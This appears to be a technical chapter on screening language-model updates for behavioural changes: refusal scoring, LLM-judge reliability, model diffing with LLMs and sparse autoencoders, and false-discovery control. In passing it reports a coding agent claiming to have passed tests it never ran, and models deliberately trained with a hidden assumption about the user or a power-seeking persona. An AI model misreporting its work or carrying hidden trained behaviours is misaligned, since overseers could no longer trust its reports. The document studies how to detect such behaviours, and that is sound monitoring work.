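A trained classifier learns from labelled examples, so it can recognise refusals that contain no phrase from a predefined list. *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* (2024) compares phrase matching with WildGuard, a classifier trained to detect harmful content and refusals. The two methods gave similar overall trends, but phrase matching differed slightly from human labels on harmful prompts, so the paper uses WildGuard for its main safety results.

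The categories in a classifier's training examples limit what it can detect. Kashif and colleagues ran toxic-bert, a classifier trained on toxic comments, on all 154 confirmed refusals from their two sets of prompts, and it flagged none. HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive words, matched every refusal, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is an entry in HurtLex. Without that entry, the dictionary matched 21% of the refusals in one set and 25% in the other.

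An LLM judge needs only written instructions, so a company can define a new label in minutes. The judge can also consider the whole answer, including whether help follows an apology. But its verdicts depend heavily on which model is used. When Kashif and colleagues asked four small judges whether responses were biased, a one-billion-parameter Gemma judge flagged almost 99% of the refusals, while a Mistral judge flagged at most 2%. A judge may also refuse to label sensitive text, which is one reason *Think Before Refusal* relies on phrase matching and human review. Judges are also inconsistent. Claude Sonnet, for example, reversed some of its own verdicts.

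Someone has to define the labels before a rule, classifier or LLM judge can assign them. *Dialect vs Demographics* counts a response that asks for clarification as a refusal, because the task required an answer. Under that definition, a model that began asking more clarifying questions would appear to refuse more often. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate label for responses that open with a disclaimer about being an AI and then answer. In one set, such disclaimers appeared in 28 of 160 scored responses about Americans and 8 of 137 about North Koreans.

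A request can also fail before the model writes anything. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* sent 7,664 prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the provider's input filter blocked 794 of them, slightly more than the 790 the model refused. Of the blocked prompts, 517 came from sets that other researchers had labelled harmless. A provider could change such a filter without changing the model, so a screen should record the API's stop reason and count blocked requests separately.

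Parikh avoids much of this interpretation through its choice of tasks. Some prompts allow only a one-word or yes-or-no answer, which a program can score by exact match. For coding agents, the test environment logs every command. Comparing the log with an agent's claims can reveal that the agent reported passing tests it never ran, which an LLM judge reading only the final message might not notice.

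### Label flips in the batching study

Kadadekar's study of batch settings shows how many label flips can come from the scoring. The same model answered each prompt at temperature zero under different batch conditions. Kadadekar included both safety prompts, such as harmful requests, and ordinary questions about knowledge and reasoning. If batching disturbed all outputs equally, labels should flip about as often in both groups.

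The first experiment covered three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and produced 31,410 scored outputs. Safety labels flipped in 0.51% of cases and labels on the ordinary questions in 0.14%, which suggested that batching affects safety in particular. However, only 17 of the 63 candidate flips mentioned in the first section were genuine. In many of the others, the model had reworded a refusal and the automatic scorer had given it a different label. After this correction, the estimated flip rate was about 0.16%, or one output in 600. There was only one reviewer, so it is unknown how often a second would have agreed.

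An extension to 15 models, with 127,224 records, found no general tendency for labels to flip more often on safety prompts than on ordinary questions. The flip rate on safety prompts was 0.94 times the rate on ordinary questions. Flips from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. The share of safety labels that flipped ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and the study did not detect a relationship between this share and the type of safety training.

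The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was output instability, the share of its outputs whose text changed at all under batching. The correlation was 0.909, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.97. A company could therefore find fragile models by comparing texts, without labelling anything, though the correlation may be partly an artefact. A label cannot flip unless the text changes, and the extension used a pattern-based scorer with no manual correction. If rewording often causes that scorer to mislabel outputs, as it did in the first experiment, models whose text changes more often will also produce more false flips.

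A further experiment tested whether results depend on which other requests share a batch. It found no overall effect in 14,250 records, although it could reliably detect only differences of at least 4.7 percentage points. Of the 31 flips, 28 went in the unsafe direction. This imbalance deserves a follow-up, but the software could confirm in only 22% of cases that requests had shared a batch.

Ordinary sampling can cause far more flips than batching. Rath ran unmodified models repeatedly at a temperature of 0.3 and counted how often a refusal in one run became a stereotyped answer in another. The share was 0.3% for Gemma-2-2B, 14.5% for SmolLM2-1.7B and 27% for OLMo-2-1B. After three separate rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, SmolLM2 had replaced 7.9% to 11.6% of its original refusals with stereotyped answers. These shares are below the unmodified model's 14.5%, so they alone are not evidence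 that fine-tuning damaged the model.

### Formatting scored as lost ability

Labels can also flip because a model presents its answers differently. In the best-known example, from 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT. They sent the models' solutions to 50 easy programming problems straight to the automatic grader of the website LeetCode. The share of solutions that the grader accepted fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5. Many people took the results as proof that ChatGPT was getting worse.

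The June versions had started to put Markdown markers around their code, which chat windows use to format code for display. The grader treated the markers as part of the program and rejected it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed this out soon after the study appeared. In a revised version of the study, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text before grading and found that GPT-4 had improved from 52% to 70%. The new format would have broken any software that ran the output directly, but it did not mean that GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

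Narayanan and Kapoor also criticised a test that asked models whether numbers were prime, on which GPT-4's accuracy had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "yes" and zero by always answering "no". After Chen and colleagues added 500 numbers that were not prime, the decline was from 84% to 51%. The choice of numbers therefore exaggerated the decline but did not account for all of it.

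The same kind of error can still affect tests of small models. Rath's program extracts the letter A, B or C from each answer. A common fallback is to take the first of these letters found anywhere in the text. In models whose answer format had drifted during training, this rule would have supplied up to 91% of the recorded answers, almost all of them "A". Rath removed the fallback and excluded models if the program could read fewer than half of their answers.

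### When a judge's errors cancel

A judge that makes mistakes can still measure change accurately if it makes the same mistakes on both versions. Suppose it correctly labels a share s of real refusals and wrongly labels a share f of compliant answers as refusals. If the true refusal rate is r, the measured rate is

$$m=sr+f(1-r)=f+(s-f)\,r$$

When s and f are the same for both versions, the difference between the measured rates is

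$$m_{\text{new}}-m_{\text{ref}}=(s-f)\,(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{ref}})$$

The constant f cancels out. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, a true rise from 10% to 20% is measured as a rise from 18% to 26%. Both measured rates are too high, but the measured change is in the right direction and is four-fifths of the true change. If the model has not changed, the expected difference is zero, as in Kaplan's null tests.

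This cancellation applies to averages. For individual prompts, the effect depends on whether the errors are consistent or random. A judge that always mistakes a certain kind of answer for a refusal will usually mislabel both versions' answers, so the pair will not be flagged. But if the judge mislabels 10% of compliant answers at random, it will give different labels to 18% of pairs in which both answers comply (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). These pairs would be false alarms, even if the overall refusal rate were stable.

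The errors stop cancelling when the changed model's style affects how often the judge errs. Suppose the true refusal rate stays at 10%, but the changed model words its refusals so gently that the judge recognises only 60% of them instead of 90%. The measured rate then falls from 18% to 15%. The phrase rule in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* is a more extreme case. If the LLM judges are taken as correct, the rule overestimates GPT-5 mini's refusal rate by 11.9 points and underestimates Opus 5's by 4.5, so the measured difference between the two models is off by 16.4 points.

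A blind spot is worse, because if a judge applies a label equally often whether or not the behaviour is present, then s = f and the measured difference is zero, however much the model has changed. Kashif and colleagues found an example in tests for bias. In their first set of prompts, Llama refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. None of the seven tools they used, four of them LLM judges, identified this difference. The two judges that distinguished between responses at all usually rated a polite refusal as unbiased. When the researchers added the refusals to the data, the Mistral judge's disparity ratio between the two groups fell from 4.96 to 3.78.

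By this measure, a model that began refusing questions about one group after a change could appear fairer. A more accurate judge would not solve the problem, because it assesses one response at a time and the unfairness is in how often the model refuses questions about each group. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside the bias scores.

### Replacing the judge

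Errors also fail to cancel if an old judge scored the reference model and a new judge scores the changed one. Keeping the reference model's outputs and having the new judge rescore them fixes this, but only if the new judge can still tell good outputs from bad ones.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same machine-learning research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change. All scores can shift up or down together, the ranking of the proposals can change, or the scores can bunch together until they no longer separate strong proposals from weak ones.

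| New judge | Average shift, in standard deviations | Top 30% of proposals replaced | Increase over re-running one version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The new version of Gemma was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. Much of the ranking also changed, so adding a constant to every score cannot correct the difference. A company that checked only the average shift might conclude that little had changed, because the interval for that shift includes zero.

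The new Mistral judge gave 93% of proposals the same score. Its comments were still specific, and the number of defects it listed separated flawed proposals from clean ones better than its predecessor's count did. On a set of code reviews, the same judge could still distinguish good from bad, so a company has to test a new judge on its own task. A company that used the faulty scores to compare two versions of a model would find almost no difference between them, even after rescoring both sets of outputs.

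Zhang and Yang propose a check that takes about 200 calls to the judges, using examples that include known clean and flawed ones.

1. If more than half of the new judge's scores fall on one value, or it barely separates clean from flawed examples, do not use it.
2. If the ranking has changed more than it does when one version scores the examples twice, rescore everything or keep the old judge.
3. If the ranking has held but more than 10% of examples have crossed the pass mark, adjust the new scores to match the old scale.

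Zhang and Yang chose the exact thresholds after seeing data from these three replacements, so success on them would prove little. They then froze the thresholds and tested a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 as the judge. The check indicated that an adjustment was needed. On a larger pool, the two judges put 33% of the proposals on opposite sides of the pass mark, and the adjustment reduced this to 19%.

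### When the reference labels are wrong

A judge can also look worse than it is because the labels used to grade it are wrong. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote answers from passages with a planted error and also served as the judges. Any flag on an answer that avoided the planted error counted as a false alarm, so the judges appeared to wrongly flag 35% of answers that refused or said the evidence was insufficient, and 90% of answers that pointed out a conflict in the passages.

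A person reviewed 25 apparent false alarms and found that none were real, mostly because the answers contained some other error. For example, the judge correctly flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim about the US Securities and Exchange Commission but credited the agency with an accounting rule that, according to the passages, came from a different body. The reference labels also overstated the number of misses, since only 6 of 9 apparent misses were real.

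One person reviewed the cases, which the researchers had chosen to explain the errors rather than estimate how common they were. Even in a random sample of 25 cases, finding no false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm share of up to about 12%. The result is nearly the reverse of Kadadekar's, where 46 of 63 flips came from the scorer.

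## Finding differences that nobody specified in advance

A classifier detects only behaviour that someone chose in advance, so one built to detect refusals will not reveal that a new version has started inventing citations. Other methods, which researchers call model diffing, start from the outputs and generate plain-language descriptions of what changed, such as "the new version uses more tables". A program can then check each description against new pairs of answers.

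*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) is an early system of this kind. GPT-4o read small batches of paired answers and named dimensions on which the two models differed, such as formal versus friendly. Two LLM judges then compared the answers on each dimension, and the program dropped any dimension on which the judges barely agreed or the models barely differed. If the remaining dimensions did not show which model had written which answer in a pair, the program prompted GPT-4o for new dimensions that might separate the models. The resulting ratings distinguished Llama 3 70B from GPT-4 with 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

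Report Cards, another forerunner from 2024, summarises a model's behaviour in prose. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) object that neither system tests its findings rigorously enough to rule out chance.

Dunlap and colleagues measured what their system, VibeCheck, missed, which is rare in this field. Earlier research had listed ten differences between ChatGPT's answers and human ones, based on comparisons by 200 people. VibeCheck found eight, but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts and that it keeps strictly to the question where people digress. With only ten differences, the 95% interval for the share missed is wide, from 3% to 56%. Missing fabrication is still serious, and Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked it because GPT models share that weakness.

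### Describing pairs and grouping the descriptions

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, use an improved version of this approach.

1. Collect one answer from each model to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Have an LLM list the differences within each pair and name the model that shows each one more strongly.
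3. Replace "Model A" and "Model B" in the descriptions with the same placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" land in the same group. Keep a record of the original names.
4. Embed the descriptions and cluster the embeddings.
5. Have an LLM summarise each cluster as one testable hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
6. Attribute the behaviour to whichever model most of the cluster's original descriptions named. Discard the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.
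7. Have an LLM judge check each hypothesis, first on the pairs that produced it and then on 500 new prompts. The judge sees the two answers in random order and does not know which model the hypothesis refers to.

Suppose 40 descriptions mention tables. If 34 (85%) say that the changed model uses more of them, the program keeps the hypothesis. If only 22 (55%) do, it discards the cluster, because the two versions seem to use tables about equally often.

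The new prompts are necessary because any pattern found by searching 1,000 pairs will fit those pairs partly by luck. Clustering will probably miss a difference that appears in only one or two pairs, however serious it is.

### Comparing the frequencies of features

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, find candidate differences with a tool that researchers developed for studying the inside of language models. When a language model reads a text, it computes a long vector of numbers for each token. Single numbers in this vector are hard to interpret because each usually contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder converts the vector x into a longer vector a, and then reconstructs x from it:

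$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The autoencoder learns the matrices W and the vectors b during training, and σ is a fixed function applied to each entry. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises many active entries in a, so only a few are active on any one token. The entries of a, called features, tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. For example, one might be active on text about dogs. To label a feature, an LLM compares ten phrases that activate it with ten that do not.

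For model diffing, the program runs both models' answers through a single "reader" model, in this case Llama 3.3 70B with an autoencoder that has 65,536 features. The reader needs only text, so the method also works on closed models. For each feature i, the program computes the difference

$$\Delta_i=\frac{n_i^{\text{new}}}{N^{\text{new}}}-\frac{n_i^{\text{ref}}}{N^{\text{ref}}}$$

where N is the number of answers from a version and n_i is the number in which the feature is active on at least one token. If a feature for table syntax is active in 120 of 1,000 new answers and 10 of 1,000 old ones, the difference is 11 percentage points. The program takes up to 200 features with the largest differences, and an LLM relabels them and merges them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge then checks these against the answers.

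Comparing models' outputs without specifying what to look for can uncover oddities that no test designer would have thought of. LLaVA-Next is a model that can process images, built by fine-tuning the language model Vicuna. Jiang and colleagues compared the two and found that LLaVA-Next sometimes inserts stray words such as "nobody" or "everybody" into its answers.

The method can propose only differences that its features cover. Jiang and colleagues found existing labels for 61,521 of the 65,536 features. They suggest that some labels are missing because Goodfire, the company that released the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features. A company looking for harmful changes might need those features.

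### The head-to-head comparison

In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues compared the two methods on three pairs of models. They changed the autoencoder method so that the reader model also saw the prompt, because the meaning of a reply like "yes, you should" depends on whether the question was about helping a friend or hurting one.

They score each hypothesis h by its frequency and its accuracy on n new pairs. The judge's verdict J is 1 if the behaviour is stronger in the model that the hypothesis names, −1 if it is stronger in the other model, and 0 if the hypothesis does not apply or the judge cannot separate the answers. Then

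$$f(h)=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }J\neq 0}{n},\qquad \mathrm{acc}(h)=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }J=1}{\text{number of pairs with }J\neq 0}$$

Frequency (f) is how often the hypothesis applies, and accuracy (acc) is how often it identifies the right model when it does. Earlier work combined the two into a single score, equivalent to f × (2 × acc − 1). A hypothesis that applies to 10% of pairs and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every pair and is right 55% of the time.

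| Model pair | Hypothesis about the changed model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fine-tuned on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | LLM | 100% | 3.4% |
| Same | Gives counter-intuitive or potentially harmful advice, often with too much confidence | Autoencoder | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Same | Gives much shorter answers | LLM | 94.2% | 82.6% |
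| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, preview of a new version | Uses tables to organise information | LLM | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Same | Uses more table syntax, such as the characters that separate columns | Autoencoder | 95.7% | 9.2% |

The harmful-advice hypothesis from the LLM method applied to only 17 of the 500 new pairs, and the judge chose the fine-tuned model in all 17. With so few cases, the 95% interval for its accuracy extends down to 80%. Its combined score is 0.034, while the hypothesis about shorter answers scores 0.73. This is a good reason to report how often a hypothesis applies separately from its accuracy, because a reviewer who ranked hypotheses by combined score would see the one about shorter answers long before the one about harmful advice.

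How often a hypothesis applies depends heavily on its wording. The autoencoder method's version of the harmful-advice hypothesis applied five times as often, probably because it also covers advice that is merely counter-intuitive, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of how often the model gives harmful advice. Wording also affected how interesting the hypotheses seemed to three LLMs, which gave the plain statement about harmful advice an average rating of 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5 and the broader one 4.33.

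The Gemini comparison is closest to what a company faces after an ordinary update. Both methods found that the preview used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers with a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The share with equations in LaTeX, a typesetting language, had also risen, from 5.2% to 11.1%. But many of the other hypotheses were weak. Average accuracy was 63% for the LLM method and 72% for the autoencoder method, where chance is 50%. For the two deliberately fine-tuned models, both methods averaged above 87%.

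Kempf and colleagues also looked for the points in an answer where the two models' next-token probabilities differed most, sampled 20 continuations from each model there, and had an LLM describe how the continuations differed. The differences it described were mostly in formatting, such as whether a model marks a heading with hash signs or bold type.

The third pair included a version of Gemma 2 from an earlier study, which shares three authors with this one. That version had been trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this, but both reported shorter answers and repetitive text, which were real side effects of the training.

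To find out why, Kempf and colleagues first confirmed that the model did show the assumption when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. However, an LLM rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring it out. The researchers sampled 200 answers per model to each of the 57, and a judge found the assumption in fewer than 7% of answers from either model, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts also showed no difference. The judge was also unreliable. In two answers about packing for Morocco, it treated the phrase "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one but not in the other. Still, the main problem was that the behaviour hardly appeared in the outputs, so a better way of comparing them would probably not have found it.

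### Why the autoencoder's creators report better results

Jiang and colleagues report that their method finds larger differences than LLM methods while processing two to eight times fewer tokens. Kempf and colleagues found the two approaches about equally accurate. The papers share an author, Neel Nanda, and much of their disagreement comes from differences in the experiments.

Jiang and colleagues' autoencoder method had its clearest advantage when they compared one model with nine others. For example, they found that the share of answers inviting further interaction was 46 percentage points higher for Grok-4 than for any of the other models. When they compared only two sets of answers, the autoencoder's hypotheses covered about the same share of answers as the LLM's, or slightly less. The autoencoder method also uses fewer tokens relative to the LLM methods when more models are compared,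 because the program computes each answer's features once and can reuse them in every comparison. It used 3.5 million tokens for the ten-model comparisons, while the LLM methods used 25 to 28 million. To compare LLaVA-Next with Vicuna, it used 0.7 million, while the LLM methods used 1.3 to 1.7 million.

The LLM methods they used for comparison were also simpler. One summarised the descriptions in batches, and the other sorted them into exactly ten clusters and labelled each from five examples. Kempf and colleagues' version does not fix the number of clusters, and it discards clusters that do not clearly point to one model.

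The two papers also measure success differently. Jiang and colleagues use the average difference in how often a behaviour appears, which mixes frequency with accuracy. They also tested their method on known differences, with mixed results. The autoencoder scored 0.75 out of 1 at recovering the genre that distinguished two sets of film descriptions, while GPT-5 scored 0.90. For changes of tone, the autoencoder scored 0.80 and GPT-5 scored 0.78.

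A company comparing one new version with one old version therefore has little reason to expect an autoencoder to find more than an LLM would. The autoencoder might still save money if the company compares each release with many earlier ones. It also tends to describe smaller details, such as the characters in a table, while an LLM describes the behaviour as a whole.

### Controlling false discoveries

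Testing dozens of hypotheses accumulates false alarms, just as testing a model every day does. If 40 hypotheses are all false and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes is 87%.

Pope and colleagues addressed this in May 2026 with a pipeline for finding the side effects of modifying a model.

1. Cluster the prompts by topic, or use existing categories, and collect answers from both models.
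2. In each cluster, set some prompts aside. Show GPT-5 twenty answers per model to the remaining prompts and have it write one hypothesis about how the models differ.
3. Give a second LLM the hypothesis with one prompt and answer from the set-aside part, without revealing which model wrote the answer. Have it score from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the hypothesis's description of the reference model. Repeat this for 80 to 400 answers, half from each model.
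4. Compute the AUROC of these scores, counting the reference model's answers as the ones that should score higher. Obtain a p-value with the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether the scores of one group tend to be higher than those of the other.
5. Apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values of all the hypotheses.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted hypotheses that are false. To keep it at or below a level q, sort the m p-values from smallest to largest and compare the k-th one with the cutoff (k/m) × q. Find the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its cutoff, and accept the first k hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and q = 5%, the calculation might look like this:

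| Rank k | p-value | Cutoff | At or below cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.200 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The largest rank that meets its cutoff is 5, so the procedure accepts the first five hypotheses, including the third. The Bonferroni correction would accept only the two with p-values below 0.005, and using no correction would accept six.

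The cutoffs work because a false hypothesis has a probability t of getting a p-value below t. At a cutoff of (k/m) × q, the expected number of false hypotheses that pass is at most m × (k/m) × q = kq, which is a share q of the k accepted. If the tests are independent or related in certain ways, the share of false hypotheses averages at most q over many runs, but a single list may contain a larger share.

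A hypothesis that passes this test has helped an LLM tell the two models apart, but parts of it may still be wrong. The hypotheses tend to be long and combine several differences, and one accurate clause can be enough for the whole hypothesis to pass. GPT-5 also summarises the accepted hypotheses as general themes, which the pipeline does not test statistically. Readers of the final report should therefore check important themes against the answers.

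### Planted personas and real modifications

To see whether the pipeline finds known changes, Pope and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to answer as someone with a certain trait, such as an interest in music or in acquiring power. They planted 36 such personas and tested each with prompts about the other 35. The pipeline recovered the planted persona in all four runs of every test.

This standard is lenient because a run succeeded if at least one of up to 35 accepted hypotheses matched the persona. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the matches, and it agreed with two human raters on 83% and 77% of cases. If it wrongly matched 5% of unrelated hypotheses to the persona, a set of 35 such hypotheses would contain at least one false match 83% of the time.

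The share of prompt clusters that led to a matching hypothesis is more informative. It averaged 65% and ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights to 88% for a desire to influence the world. The 10% may be partly because the model rarely expressed opposition to LGBTQ rights even when instructed to. The personas were also fairly easy to detect (the average AUROC was 0.94) because the instruction was in every prompt.

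The pipeline was then applied to three real modifications. Reasoning distillation trained a Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, knowledge editing changed ten facts directly in another Llama model's weights, and unlearning trained an older Llama model to forget Harry Potter. The prompts came from statements about personality and values, openings of Wikipedia sentences, and questions that invite common misconceptions. The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs.

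| Modification | Personality and values (of 135) | Wikipedia openings (of 50) | Misconceptions (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Knowledge editing | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

After reasoning distillation, the model stayed closer to the question and rejected harmful suggestions more consistently. After knowledge editing, it often digressed into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. One of the ten edits had made the Albanian capital Tirana the answer to a question about where someone lived, so Pope and colleagues think the content of the edits spread to unrelated topics. A conventional test, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, had shown almost no change in the edited model. After unlearning, the model more often left sentences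 unfinished or got facts wrong, but none of the accepted hypotheses mentioned Harry Potter.

Pope and colleagues cite the result for unlearning, where the pipeline reported zero differences, as evidence that it does not invent them. This is encouraging, since each run tested 135 hypotheses and so had many chances to accept a false one. But the two models were not identical, so the correct number of differences was unknown. A null test, which compares identical models, would be a stronger check because any accepted hypothesis would be false.

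The results also depend on which LLM does the scoring. Replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite reduced the average number of accepted hypotheses per prompt set from 29 to 14 for knowledge editing, and from 3.3 to 0.3 for unlearning. The correction limits false discoveries with any scorer, but a less capable scorer may miss more real differences.

### Missed differences and the choice of prompts

Researchers can test a proposed difference on new answers, but this doesn't help them find differences the method missed. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot reveal undetected differences. They knew about the hidden gender assumption only because someone had planted it. To measure misses, researchers therefore need planted changes or an independent list of differences, such as the one used for VibeCheck. Neither shows how many unexpected changes a method overlooks in a real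 update.

The statistical test can also miss real differences, because its p-values count only differences in the hypothesised direction. If GPT-5 describes a real difference but swaps the two models, the pipeline discards the hypothesis. Pope and colleagues report that this sometimes happened with the misconception questions.

Rare behaviours are especially hard to confirm this way. If a share p of the changed model's answers shows an unmistakable new behaviour and the scores of all the others differ only by chance, the AUROC is 0.5 + p/2. With 400 scored answers, a hypothesis that is the only real one among 135 needs an AUROC of about 0.60 to pass, so a behaviour in one answer out of five would pass only about half the time. At the 3.4% frequency of the harmful-advice hypothesis, the AUROC would be 0.517. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 7,100 scored answers by Pope and colleagues'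 planning formula, even with no correction for multiple tests. Grouping prompts by topic can help a great deal, because harmful financial advice might appear in most answers within a cluster about money.

All of this assumes that some prompts bring out the behaviour. The unlearned model seemed unchanged on questions about values, and its problems appeared only when it had to complete sentences about people and institutions. Some topics also expose more differences than others. In the persona experiment, prompts about opposition to LGBTQ rights exposed 87% of the other planted personas, while prompts about conservative politics exposed 41%. A company can add prompts close to its training material, but it then has to guess where a change might appear, though not what the change will be.

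A random sample of users' prompts avoids the need to guess which prompts will reveal a change, but it often misses rare situations. If one prompt in 5,000 triggers a new behaviour, a sample of 1,000 has an 18% chance of including at least one. A service that answers 10 million prompts a day would receive about 2,000 of them daily.

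## Setting thresholds and measuring what a screen misses

Every screen that scores pairs, prompts or versions needs a cutoff. A null test, which compares the reference model with itself, can supply one without human labels. The share of null pairs that score above a cutoff is the false-positive rate at that cutoff. For example, a company willing to accept false alarms on 5% of unchanged pairs would set the cutoff at the 100th highest of 2,000 null scores.

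That cutoff is an estimate. With 2,000 null pairs, the true false-positive rate is probably between 4.1% and 6.0%, or about 4,000 to 6,000 false flags among the 99,500 unchanged pairs in the running example. Strict cutoffs are less certain because they depend on a few extreme scores. For a false-positive rate of 0.45%, the cutoff is the ninth highest null score, and the true rate could be from 0.2% to 0.8%. The uncertainty is greatest when the screen gives one score per model version. A company with 40 null comparisons between versions would put a 5% cutoff at the second highest score, and the true rate could be from under 1% to 13%.

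### Costs and reviewers' time

A tolerated false-alarm rate is a reasonable starting point, but the best cutoff also depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Flagging a pair is worthwhile when the expected cost of leaving a real change unread exceeds the expected cost of reading an unchanged pair, which is when

$$\frac{P(\text{score}\mid\text{changed})}{P(\text{score}\mid\text{unchanged})}>\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\times\frac{\text{unchanged pairs}}{\text{changed pairs}}$$

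The last factor is 199 in the running example. If a miss is 199 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag every pair whose score is more typical of changed pairs than of unchanged ones. The table shows three other ratios, assuming that the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width and that a 5% false-positive rate gives 90% recall.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | False-positive rate | Changes found (of 500) | False flags |
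|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6% | 335 | 640 |
| 100 | 4.5% | 445 | 4,450 |
| 1,000 | 18% | 489 | 18,000 |

A team checking medical advice might accept the last row, and a team checking tone the first.

The cutoff may instead depend on how much reviewers have time to read. A team that can read only 500 pairs should raise the cutoff until the screen flags 500. Under the same assumptions, it would find about 270 changes, compared with about 41 if it read 500 of the original flags at random. But if the screen always flags the 500 highest-scoring pairs, the number of flags no longer shows whether the model has changed. The team can keep that information by also counting how many pairs exceed the cutoff from the null test.

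### Why a cutoff may fail elsewhere

A cutoff tuned on one model can fail on another because models differ in how much they vary from run to run. When Rath reran unmodified models, the share of their refusals that became stereotyped answers ranged from 0.3% to 27%. One model's share also differed between two computers, at 10.1% on an Apple workstation and 14.5% on an Nvidia GPU. A company that set its cutoff on the workstation could mistake ordinary variation on the GPU for damage.

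Rath originally used two fixed cutoffs but dropped both. One required a correlation of at least 0.5 between the reference and changed models' per-question refusal rates. Rath reports that two of the reference models were too inconsistent to reach it, and that one model passed or failed depending on the hardware. Rath had chosen the other cutoff after seeing the results it would be used to evaluate.

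The choice of test prompts also affects how accurate a predictor appears. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) predicted from the text of a request whether each of 44 models would respond harmfully. The predictor's AUROC was 0.856 when they split the requests at random into training and test sets, but 0.651 when they tested it on whole categories of request that it had not seen in training. Random splits let the predictor learn which categories were risky, which helped little on new ones. In simulations with the AUROC held at 0.80, the shape of the score distribution alone determined whether choosing a model for each request did more or less harm than always using the same one.

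The author of the test cases can have a similar effect. Frias's combination of cosine and word overlap, for example, dropped to near chance on texts from a separate writing session. A company should therefore test a cutoff on categories and authors that were not used to choose it, and repeat the null test whenever the reference model, prompts or hardware change. Repeating the null test takes little work because it needs no labels. Checking recall is harder because it requires examples of real changes.

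### What reviewing flags cannot reveal

Reviewers who read all 5,425 flagged pairs learn that 450 are real changes. They cannot tell from this whether the screen missed no changes or 10,000, because they have seen none of the other 94,575 pairs.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, give an example from their own company's product, an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automated gate checked 100 test conversations and failed none of them. People who read the full transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations, all of which a team that read only failed conversations would have missed.

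An LLM judge in the same system had often flagged such problems, noting a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But its scoring form had categories only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, so 113 of its 114 notes about confirmations or the shopping cart ended up under brand voice. The gate didn't use these scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. This is one company's system, and its gate checked for defects rather than changes, but a screen for changes can have the same fault if nobody reads what it passes.

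### Auditing the unflagged pairs

A direct way to measure what a screen misses is to review a random sample of unflagged pairs. Suppose reviewers read 600 and find no changes. If the true share of changed pairs among those unflagged is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)⁶⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.5%, so the review rules out higher rates with 95% confidence. In general, finding no changes in a sample of n pairs puts the 95% upper limit on r at about 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

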